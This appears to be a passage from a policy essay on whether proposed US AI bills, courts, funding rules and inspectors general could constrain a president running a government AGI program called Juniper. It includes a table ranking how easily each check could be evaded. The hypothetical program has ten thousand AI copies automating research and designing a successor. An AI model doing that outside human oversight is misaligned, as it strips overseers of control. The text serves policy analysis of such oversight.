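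The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, comes closest to dealing with Juniper's risks. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Department's AI testing center could require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models improve and to maintain human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let the center ban fully automated AI research. If a private company built Juniper, officials could keep the ten thousand copies from designing a successor. Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately.

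In a government program, the Commerce Secretary would send that order to the Secretary of War or the Energy Secretary. The president could fire any of them and would settle any dispute between them. The draft's liability rules would not help much either, because the law limits suits against the federal government. A 1988 Supreme Court decision also protects many military contractors from liability when they build what the government specified.

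None of the three bills would therefore reliably bind a state-led program. Courts usually assume that a law regulating a "person" doesn't cover the federal government unless Congress makes that clear. Leaving state laws in place wouldn't solve this problem, because states generally can't regulate federal operations without Congress's permission.

Congress can give that permission, and it has done so for secret facilities. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past violations of hazardous waste rules at a uranium plant. Six months later Congress changed the law so that states could fine federal sites, including weapons plants. An AGI bill could similarly name federal agencies and their contractors, cover internal use, and cut off money for any model without the required approval. The added text would be short, but it would turn a bill about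 companies into a fight over presidential power.

### Which checks would be hardest to evade

The table ranks the checks from hardest to easiest for a determined president to evade. The order is a judgment and assumes that at least one chamber of Congress is willing to resist.

| Check | Status in December 2026 | Likely way around it | Main obstacle for the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate funding for each stage | Congress controls federal spending but has no such rule for AGI | Use a company's money, or hide the purpose | Federal work stops unless Congress acts |
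| A board whose approval takes a fixed number of votes | Does not exist | Fire opponents and get allies confirmed | The Senate can leave the seats empty, which stops the program |
| Courts | Available, but slow and deferential | Keep possible plaintiffs from learning enough to sue | Defying a final ruling would be public and politically costly |
| Committees' right to information | In force, with many exceptions | Brief a few leaders, late or incompletely | Committees can hold up money and nominees |
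| Inspectors general | In force, but weakened by the 2025 dismissals | Block the inquiry or fire the inspector | Congress should learn that it happened |
| Removal protection for regulators | Probably void for most commissions | Fire the members | Almost none |

As they stand, the three bills would rank below all of these, because a president could avoid them by having the government build the model.

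Staged funding ranks first because the president would need someone else's cooperation to continue the program, whereas an inspector general or a committee needs cooperation from the president's officials. Staged funding would rank several places lower if AI companies paid for the program. The fixed-vote board has a similar advantage but ranks lower because a president needs only a few friendly nominees and a Senate majority to get past it.

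Whether courts or congressional committees are the stronger check could depend on how secret the program is. If the government seized a company in public, a judge could stop the seizure within weeks, while a committee might still be arranging hearings. If Juniper were already running in a classified laboratory, no judge might ever get a case, but a few members of Congress would at least be supposed to know that the program existed.
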